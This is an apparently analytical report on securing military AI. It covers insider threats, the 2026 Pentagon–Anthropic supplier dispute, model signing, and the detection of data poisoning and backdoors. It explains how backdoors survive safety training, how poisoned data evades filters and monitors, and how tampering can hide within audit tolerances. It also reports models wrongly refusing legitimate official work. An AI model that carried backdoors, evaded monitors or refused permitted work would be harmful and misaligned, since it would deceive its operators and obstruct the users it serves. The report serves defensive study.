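An employee may be able to attack an AI system without breaking into anything. Banerjee and Aarne consider an insider attack moderately likely, because heavy penalties deter people but legitimate access makes success easier. They worry about executives, who can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need, and about junior engineers, who handle data and weights directly and attract less attention. Either could alter training data, approve a doctored model or turn off a safeguard, and the logs would show only authorised activity.

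Known cases at AI companies have mostly involved theft. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in an executive conference room, an allegation that remains unproven. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the device was plugged into the back of a television and that the company had evidence of plans to plant more. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

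The room had no camera when the device was installed. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded the engineer near the room nearly a dozen times in the previous month, and an unattended bag in another room contained his identification and a similar device. An insider who makes a change at his own desk may leave no physical evidence of this kind.

An earlier case shows how long an insider can go unnoticed. In an indictment unsealed in 2024, US prosecutors accused a Google software engineer of uploading more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two Chinese AI start-ups. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that, according to prosecutors, he first copied material into a notes application and converted it to PDF files to avoid detection. They also said that a colleague had scanned his badge at the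 office to make him appear present. If so, the badge records were false even though the upload records were accurate, and investigators could tell which to trust only by checking them against other evidence.

An insider might poison a model with one upload of a few hundred training examples, whereas stealing 500 files requires many separate acts, any of which might raise an alarm. Requiring two people to approve every change to training data or weights would make poisoning harder, provided that the second person examines the change. An insider could still choose examples that look harmless, or recruit the second person.

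### Access kept for later

States have already broken into infrastructure networks in peacetime and kept their access. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. It targeted communications, energy, transport and water organisations, among others, including some in Guam, where the United States has major military bases. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because the choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. China denies involvement.

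The group relied on real user accounts and on administrative tools already on the networks, so malware scanners had little to find. It left mostly small oddities in the records, such as an administrator's account in use at an unusual hour. An organisation that deletes its login records after a few months cannot properly investigate a five-year intrusion.

The same approach would suit an attack on military AI. An enemy with access to the management controllers in a ministry's data centre would have no reason to alter the vehicle model in peacetime, so the model would still be sound during every test before the war. The enemy could then alter it on the first night of fighting, in less than a minute if Eclypsium's demonstration is a guide.

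The ministry therefore has to search for enemy access as well as for defects. It can look for accounts that nobody recognises and for firmware that differs from the manufacturer's copy. It can also replace all its keys on a regular schedule, which shuts out anyone using stolen keys even if nobody has noticed the theft. An enemy may lose access when the ministry retires a server or cancels an old account, so it would probably want several ways in. A backdoor in the weights is useful to the enemy because the ministry copies it onto every new machine.

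## Can the supplier alter or disable a military model?

An intruder has to break into a military AI system, but the supplier trained the model and may still operate the computers it runs on. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the Claude models led two American courts to consider how much power a supplier keeps once the military depends on its model.

### The dispute and the rulings

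American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The fullest public account of what followed is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court ruling from the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

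That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

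Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Anthropic received formal notices under two laws on 4 March. A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

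Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first in March and struck it down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law in question concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and that Anthropic did not fit this description.

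The federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the designation rests on a broader law, which covers manipulation by "any person" and does not require hostile intent. The majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

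Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the rest of the federal government can still buy it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the court would probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

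### "Before or during a military operation"

The government's technical case began with a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines. In a court declaration of 17 March, he said it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off "before or during a military operation".

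Michael's memorandum gave four reasons why the risk had grown: Anthropic had insisted on terms that went beyond the law, had claimed a role in approving operations, had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" during the negotiations, and had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Lin concluded that the memorandum relied mainly on the company's public statements. On the approval role, Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use while talking to a software vendor. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown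 With Anthropic* (2026). In the government's view, a commander cannot make a plan that depends on a tool if its maker may want a say at the critical moment.

Anthropic replied that it had never tried to stop an operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned, and he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Two Anthropic executives told the court that once the company hands a model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it cannot open, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask it. They said the weights stay fixed, and that to change them Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before they put it into service.

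The government offered no evidence against this description, so the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed. This is weaker evidence than an inspection, because the description came from the company whose access was in question and the ruling mentions no outside expert who checked it. However, the Pentagon was auditing the Anthropic technology it already had, and it did not claim to have found any tampering.

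In his next declaration, a week later, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. The government's lawyers later described the threat as "model poisoning" and wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Lin took this change as one sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. She also pointed out that Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

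A supplier needs a connection to the running model to interfere during an operation. Every supplier of a closed model also trains the next version, and could alter it then without such a connection. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic to keep its models sound. Lin saw no reason to infer from the company's open insistence on its terms that it would secretly sabotage a model.

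Lin also noted that the government had given no evidence that its tests would miss a planted flaw. Such evidence exists, including from Anthropic's own researchers, whose *Sleeper Agents* models kept their backdoors through safety training. The government's concern about new versions is therefore technically sound, but it applies just as much to the companies that replace Anthropic. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

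### Three ways to run the same model

What a supplier can do to a model in service depends mostly on where it runs and who administers the machines. The middle column below is based on Anthropic's description of Claude Gov. Other contracts for classified clouds may give the supplier more access.

| | Supplier's own cloud | Classified cloud | Customer's offline machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the weights | The supplier | The cloud operator or the customer | The customer |
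| Who installs a new version | The supplier, perhaps without notice | The cloud operator, after the customer approves it | The customer |
| Who can stop the service | The supplier, at once | The cloud operator or the customer | The customer, unless the software needs a licence check |
| Who can read the logs | The supplier, within the contract's limits | The cloud operator and the customer | The customer |

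A defence ministry that uses a model in the supplier's cloud sends questions over a network and cannot see which weights produced the answers. The supplier can replace the model, change its standing instructions or close the account within minutes. It can also add filters. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity as it happens, and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot affect the model's answers.

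In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC thought the limits were malicious, but the episode shows that a restriction designed for the public can interfere with legitimate official work.

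In a classified cloud, the supplier may have almost no power over the running model. The ministry has to check this, because a contractor may have left a maintenance account open for the supplier's engineers. It can list every account with access to the servers and look for connections that leave the network. It can also ask the model the same questions each week, with its randomness turned off, and investigate if the answers change. The company that operates the cloud can still alter or stop the model, so the ministry has to run the same checks on that company too.

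If a ministry holds the weights offline, the supplier has no control over the running system, except possibly through the licence. Some commercial software periodically contacts its maker to confirm that the licence is valid, or stops working after a certain date. A ministry can test for this by disconnecting the machine from every network and setting its clock forward by a year. If the model still works, probably nobody can switch it off by ending the licence. However, the ministry must then repair faults itself, and its model grows older while other countries' models improve.

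None of the three arrangements protects against a backdoor that was in the weights at delivery. An offline machine would still run the model with the backdoor in it.

A supplier can also stop providing new versions and support, wherever the model runs. The harm depends on how quickly the customer can switch. In his announcement, Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to national security but required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months to allow a smooth transition. A supplier that withdrew on the first day of a war would give no such notice. A contract can set a minimum notice period and give the ministry the right to keep running the last version it accepted. The ministry can test its backup in a week-long exercise with the main model switched off.

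### Open restrictions and hidden defects

A supplier can restrict a model through the contract, a filter around the model, or training. Lin found that the Pentagon's usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. The appeals court's majority stressed Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These findings are compatible, because training before delivery can make a model refuse a task even if nobody enforces the contract and the supplier has no access to the deployed model.

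The judges disagreed about whether openness makes a legal difference. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. It read "manipulate" broadly enough to include training a model to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the majority's reading presumptively covers every government contractor, The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports.

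An engineer looking for flaws can detect an open refusal much more easily than a backdoor. Suppose the supplier of a vehicle-labelling model announces that the model will not rank targets for attack. The ministry sees the refusal the first time it tries, and can buy another tool for that job or turn the contract down. If the supplier has instead planted a backdoor, the model's answer looks normal, so the ministry doesn't know there is a problem to plan for.

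A model may mistakenly apply an announced restriction to a permitted request, as a filter might confuse a question about treating nerve-gas casualties with one about making nerve gas. Judge Gregory Katsas raised a concern of this kind at the hearing in May, when he said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Such an error would be accidental, but it could stop a planner's work just as a deliberate refusal would.

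Testers can measure misfires by giving the model a large sample of the permitted tasks it will face in war. If it wrongly refused 1% of them, a test of 300 independent tasks would show at least one refusal with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The contract can support the test by requiring the supplier to list everything the model is trained to refuse and to correct any other refusal within a fixed number of days. It can also forbid changes to the list without the ministry's approval.

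A supplier's claim that a model contains nothing hidden is much harder to verify. A clean test result shows only that the testers did not trigger any hidden behaviour, and a signed promise lets the ministry penalise the supplier if the claim is false but is not evidence that it is true. A contract is more useful if it gives the ministry's investigators material to examine, such as the training records, the weights and earlier saved versions of the model. Cryptographic signing can then show that the model in service is the one they examined. A supplier may resist handing over its weights and training records because they are among its most valuable secrets. The ministry has far more power to insist on them before it signs the contract than after its staff rely on the model.

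## Checking where data and models came from

A defence ministry can check whether it received the file its supplier meant to send, what went into that file and which software is running it, without judging how the model behaves. Because these checks cover only the model's history, they can miss poisoning even when the records are complete and accurate.

### Hashes and signatures

A file's digital fingerprint is called a cryptographic hash. A common type, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

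A hash alone doesn't show who made the file. A signature solves this by tying the hash to a secret key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to do it. The supplier's software computes the hash $H(f)$ of every file that belongs to the model, such as the weights, the settings and sometimes the datasets. It puts the hashes in a list $m$ and signs the whole list with the supplier's private key $k$:

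$$m = \bigl(H(f_1), \ldots, H(f_n)\bigr), \qquad s = \text{Sign}_k(m)$$

The ministry recomputes each hash, compares it with the list, and uses the supplier's public key to check that the signature $s$ is valid for $m$. The public key can check signatures but not make them, so the supplier can give it to anyone. The ministry should get the key separately from the model, for example on paper with the contract, because an intruder who can replace the model on a website may be able to replace the key there too.

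If a file's hash differs from the one on the list, the file changed after the supplier signed the list. A broken download also changes the hash, so the ministry should download the file again before it accuses anyone of tampering. If the signature doesn't match the list, somebody altered the list or signed it with a different key.

A model can pass a signature check and still contain a backdoor. Suppose someone poisoned the vehicle-labelling model's training pictures in March and the supplier signed the finished weights in June. Every check passes, because the backdoor was already in the weights when the supplier signed them. The signature shows only that nobody without the key has changed the files since June.

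Someone who steals a supplier's signing key can sign a doctored model as the supplier. The Sigstore signing system records each signing in a public log, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. A supplier that watches the log can spot a signature it didn't make. Military suppliers may not want the public to see when they release a model, but the OpenSSF standard also works with private Sigstore installations.

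The tools for all this are ready. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version of their signing software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. Nvidia already signs the models in its NGC catalogue, according to Liu and Tsai's *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

### Compressed copies

People often use a different file from the one the developer signed. To run a language model on a laptop or a small server, they usually download a compressed copy, which stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Someone other than the developer has usually made this copy, and the developer's signature does not cover it. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor.

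The obvious way to check a compressed model is to compress the signed original again and compare the hashes. Programmers check ordinary software in a similar way, and over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, produced identical files when rebuilt in continuous tests. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 that contained a usable file, none included enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly.

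This happens because compression calculates a scale for each block of weights, and computers can round that calculation differently depending on how the software was built. The file format has no field for those build settings. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published information alone. When they supplied the missing build setting and, for some models, the missing compression recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor.

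Their result reflects a failure of record-keeping and is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the copies. A ministry can avoid the problem by doing its own compression of the signed original and signing the compressed copy. It should then test both versions, because an attacker can prepare the original weights so that the harmful behaviour appears only after an honest compression. Repeating the compression would reproduce that flaw exactly.

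### Inventories of data and components

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, including its datasets, base model, software packages and licences. It is most useful after someone outside the organisation discovers a problem with one of these items. When poisoned versions of the LiteLLM package were discovered in March 2026, an organisation with complete bills of materials could have searched them for the package within minutes. It could search for a poisoned dataset in the same way.

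*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested how much of a model's bill of materials can be filled in from public information. It ran an automatic generator on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and used the generator's own completeness score. The average was 54 out of 100, and no model reached 70. The basic identifying fields were always filled in, but only 39% of the bills of materials named any dataset, the information an investigator of data poisoning needs most.

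Because Erfan and colleagues generated the inventories themselves, their figures don't show how many suppliers give inventories to their customers. The score also checks only whether a field is filled in, not whether the entry is true. A supplier who names a dataset but leaves out the 5,000 pictures a subcontractor added would get full credit for that field. AIBoMGen, a research system they mention, deals with part of this problem. It writes and signs the inventory during training, when the software can record the hashes of the files it reads, but even a complete inventory can list a poisoned dataset under its proper name.

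### Training logs

A training log can record which data the model saw, in what order, and who changed what. To make later changes to the log visible, each entry can include the hash of the one before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry and $h_i$ its hash. If an insider deletes an entry from March, every hash after it changes. An insider who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so someone else has to hold a copy of the latest hash. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest drives whose hardware allows data to be written only once.

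Ideally, the training log would include the weights before and after each step, along with the data batch, settings and random numbers used. Storage makes this difficult. At 2 bytes per weight, one snapshot of a model with 13 billion weights takes 26 gigabytes, so 100,000 steps would take 2.6 million gigabytes for the weights alone. Keeping a snapshot every thousand steps or so would take far less storage. An auditor could then load one snapshot, repeat the next thousand steps with the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. A mismatch would suggest that training used something missing from the log.

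The repeat rarely matches exactly, because large groups of chips add numbers in varying order and round them differently. The auditor has to allow some difference, and an attacker can hide tampering within that allowance. In Liu and Tsai's work on compressed models, harmless differences between computers could conceal random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or more if the auditor had to allow for more kinds of computer. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on exactly repeatable training and on ways to store the records. Such detailed logs are therefore still closer to a research goal than a routine product.

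Checking a log won't reveal entries that were false when they were made. If a bribed engineer records poisoned pictures as a normal delivery from a contractor, the log keeps that description unchanged. But it also keeps the engineer's name and the date, which may help once someone finds the poison by another method.

### Hardware attestation

Hashes and logs describe files on a disk, while attestation checks the machine that uses them. The manufacturer puts a private key inside a chip in the machine. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and stores the hashes where later software can't erase them. The ministry then sends a random number, and the chip signs that number and the stored hashes with its key. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer. If the hashes match the approved list, the ministry knows which software the machine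 loaded.

This can expose altered firmware or serving software, and a swapped weights file if the system measures the weights. It misses changes to any component that nobody measured. It also misses changes made after loading, unless the hardware protects the memory or measures it again. Eclypsium's demonstration altered the weights after they were loaded. An attacker with physical access may also be able to extract the key from a chip, as researchers have done with some processors.

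Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell processors that support attestation, so a ministry can use it for a running model now. Attestation of training is less mature, but Erfan and colleagues mention research systems such as AICert, which uses the hardware to tie hashes of the training data and settings to the resulting model. With such a system, the bribed engineer could not claim that a model came from one dataset when it came from another. He could still poison the dataset before training, and the record that the model was trained on it would be accurate.

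### Filtering the training data

Somebody has to examine the data to find poison that was there from the start. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, recommends starting with the sources. It advises whoever compiles a dataset to attach a hash to each item, and users to discard any item whose hash has changed. This works for a fixed list of pictures, but pages collected afresh from the web have no trusted original to compare with. For those, the guidance suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That would stop an attacker who controls one expired domain, but probably not an operation like the Pravda network.

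A duplicate filter can miss poisoned documents that share only a trigger phrase. One method splits each document into overlapping runs of five words, then divides the number of runs two documents share by the total number of different runs across the two. Copies of one article score near 1. If two poisoned documents have 1,000 runs each and share only the five that contain a trigger phrase, they score 5/1,995, or about 0.0025, which is too low for any sensible filter to link them. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study would also have looked unrelated to such a filter.

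Anomaly filters remove items that look unusual. They should catch random gibberish easily, but fluent false claims much less often. They can also remove useful data, which is a particular problem for a military model. Pictures of burnt-out tanks in smoke are rare in peacetime data, so a filter might throw out the examples that the vehicle model needs most. Someone should check a sample of what the filter rejects.

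An intruder can also attack the filter. Banerjee and Aarne propose planting known bad examples in the data from time to time. If the filter stops catching them, somebody may have replaced or weakened it.

Current filters appear unable to catch some poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne report that the Phantom Transfer technique produced poisoned data that escaped detection even when the defender knew exactly what the attack was meant to do. They also know of no method for finding the data that causes inductive backdoors or subliminal learning. The task is easier for a defender worried about one specific behaviour, such as writing insecure code, who can search for examples related to it.

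### A second model that reads the examples

A language model can read training examples and flag suspicious ones. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the training data for their secretly loyal models. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in different proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mix. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5.

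| Poisoned share of the mix | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that were really poisoned. It fell as the poison became rarer, but the monitor did not necessarily get worse at its job. It flagged two innocent conversations in every mix, so its false-alarm rate $q$ was about 2%. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations between them, and it gave nine the top rating, a detection rate $r$ of roughly 40%. For a poisoned share $f$, the expected precision is

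$$\frac{f r}{f r + (1-f)\,q}$$

With these rates the formula gives 74%, 57% and 39%, close to what Lamerton and Roger found. Both rates are rough guesses because the counts are so small.

Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, and regard monitoring as a primary line of defence. That seems right when 3% of the mix is poisoned. If only 250 documents among 100 million were poisoned, the same rates would produce about 100 correct flags and 2 million false ones, so about one in every 20,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. A better monitor could improve on this, and a developer might simply delete everything flagged. But these poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence, which makes them easy to recognise, and Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler data might escape monitoring altogether.

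### How many documents to read

Sampling can also fail before the monitor reads anything, because the sample may contain no poison. If a share $f$ of the documents is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one of them is $1-(1-f)^n$. For 250 among 100 million, $f$ is 0.0000025. A 95% chance therefore requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0000025)} \approx 1{,}200{,}000$$

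Reading about 1.2 million documents at one minute each would take one person 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognise a poisoned document on sight. A monitor that catches 40% of poisoned documents would need to check about 3 million documents to have the same chance of finding one. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it would also flag 60,000 clean documents.

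Finding no poisoned documents in a small sample is weak evidence that the whole collection is clean. If a careful reader finds none in 10,000 random documents, he can be 95% confident that the poisoned share is below about 0.03%. A collection of 100 million documents could still contain up to about 30,000 poisoned ones.

Random sampling therefore works well for measuring common faults, such as wrong labels, but poorly for finding a few planted documents. The ministry can search much more effectively if it knows where each document came from. Suppose all 250 are in one contractor's delivery of 100,000. They make up 0.25% of that delivery, so a sample of about 1,200 from it has the same 95% chance of including one. Once a reader recognises a poisoned document, its wording, author or upload time may help find the others. An attacker can counter this by spreading the poisoned documents across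 many sources, but would then have to get into each of them.

If a model does the reading, it may be better to have it read every document instead of a sample. For example, if a monitor charged $1 per million tokens and the average document had 1,000 tokens, reading all 100 million documents would cost $100,000. The cost would be harder to justify for the largest pretraining sets, which contain trillions of tokens, but fine-tuning datasets are usually small enough for a model to read in full and for people to read whatever it flags.

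### Guidance and binding rules

The 2025 guidance recommends most of these checks. Under it, organisations should sign the original data, have anyone who revises the data sign the revision, and keep the history in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions. Before each training run, they should check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database. Buyers should consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier who never checked for any could easily sign it.

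NSA and its partners admit that filtering web-scale data is a "best-effort endeavor" and that they cannot yet prescribe exact methods. They recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data so that the model "forgets" it, but experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues suggest that this can fail or even backfire. Their guidance also treats gradual changes in a model's performance as a likely sign of ordinary drift and abrupt changes as a likely sign of an attack. However, a dormant backdoor causes neither kind of change, and an abrupt change on the first day of a war could occur simply because the drones are filming a battlefield.

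All this is advice. CISA, one of the agencies involved, says in its announcement *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) that defence companies are "encouraged" to review the guide.

Congress went further in the US defence policy law for 2026, which took effect on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to set a security policy for its AI systems, and required a report on threats and protective measures by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 1513, which matters more to suppliers, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering supply-chain risks, tampering, data theft and risks from staff, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* The Pentagon must weigh the cost of each requirement against its benefit, according to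 AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that once the framework exists, the Pentagon must add it to its procurement regulations and to CMMC, the programme that certifies contractors' cybersecurity. Companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon would then have to comply. Section 1513 itself places duties on the Pentagon rather than on suppliers, so until those changes are in force, a buyer who wants signed weights or a full list of training data has to require them in the contract.

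## Testing what the system does

Even with complete records of a model's origin, a defence ministry has to run the model to learn how it will behave. The ministry has to test it first alone, then inside the larger system, and finally with soldiers using it.

### From model tests to field tests

The US Air Force traditionally tests a weapon in two phases, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which the service requested. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the weapon meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, typical users try to carry out a mission with it in conditions as close as possible to combat. A weapon that fails operational testing goes back to the engineers.

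AI systems need more testing steps. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2024), has published separate frameworks for testing the model, how it integrates with other systems, how well it suits the people who use it, and how it performs in operations.

Engineers first run the vehicle-labelling model on pictures with known labels. The result depends on where they set the threshold. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them tanks. With a high threshold, the model might mark 70 vehicles as tanks and be right about 69. Its precision is 99%, but its recall, the share of tanks it finds, is only 69%. With a low threshold, it might mark 130 vehicles, 97 of them tanks, for a precision of 75% and a recall of 97%. The National Academies point out that a strike mission may need high precision and a surveillance mission high recall. A ministry that set the threshold for peacetime patrols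 would have to change it and retest the model before using the model to choose targets.

Next, engineers connect the model to the drone's video, the network and the screen. Even if the weights haven't changed, this step can expose a bug in the serving software or damage from compressing the model. Then soldiers use the system. A test of the chatbot alone, for example, could not have shown that officers would trust its false claim about the Chinese ship once it was in a standard report.

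How much each step matters depends on the system. The National Academies treat a target detector as a single element that engineers can test largely in isolation. Maven combines several such elements. They classify a pilot and an AI-equipped aircraft as a joint system, so tests have to cover how the two work together.

An AI system may also have to repeat the whole sequence. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that a conventional weapon can go through the phases once, in order, while an AI system can change at any point, even after fielding. Retraining the vehicle model on new pictures changes its weights, so the old test results no longer fully apply. The National Academies consider it certain that deployed models will encounter conditions missing from their training data, which makes retraining hard to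 avoid. In 2023 they found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. Maven, for example, was added to a major Air Force intelligence system only after that system was in service, outside the usual purchasing process.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI tests

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI systems and tests of whether they survive an attack. The manual requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The dataset should contain unfamiliar conditions and some erroneous inputs.

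Keeping this dataset secret prevents developers from tuning the model to the test. It also makes sabotage harder, because an insider who has seen the test pictures can choose a trigger that appears in none of them. The National Academies add that an adversary who can alter the test data may be able to keep an important scenario from being tested properly.

The manual tells programme managers to give testers access to the training data and the technical details of the model. It also requires survivability tests to include data poisoning and attempts to deceive the system. However, as issued in December 2024, it did not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning because the test procedures for them were not mature. It therefore left out the language models that military staff now use in Maven and on GenAI.mil.

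The Pentagon has since added more guidance. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (Department of Defense, 2025) advises developmental testers to look for unexpected behaviour and to check whether users trust a system too much or too little. A second Department of Defense guidebook (2025) covers autonomous systems, and *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports new rules for cyber tests during development.

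### Fewer testers

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E, is an independent office that checks operational tests to judge whether new American weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025, while the guidance was growing, Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and end its contractor support. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), it had 94 people and would keep 46.

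Other accounts give a much larger cut because they count differently. A June 2026 GAO report counts authorised civilian posts, filled or not, which fell by 76%, from 126 to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes the findings and reports that the office had partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in one year. The drop includes programmes that had finished testing and others that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged, so it does not measure how many weapons missed a test they needed. GAO's more worrying finding is that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes. Its staff warned that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid tests required by law. They also reported a lack of expertise in electronic warfare,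 which includes the jamming that an AI system would face in a war. GAO has not identified a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts.

Hegseth defended faster purchasing in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some merit, because people can also die when a weapon arrives too late. It is weakest for hidden defects, because a defect that testers miss during purchasing becomes a risk in operations.

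In August 2026 members of Congress complained that DOT&E had taken its public reports off its website. Readers now need a Pentagon-issued card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That danger is real, but the change also stops outside researchers from checking whether the Pentagon has corrected the faults its testers found.

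### What a clean record proves

Suppose the ministry runs its system $n$ times without a failure. If every run has the same chance $p$ of failing and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

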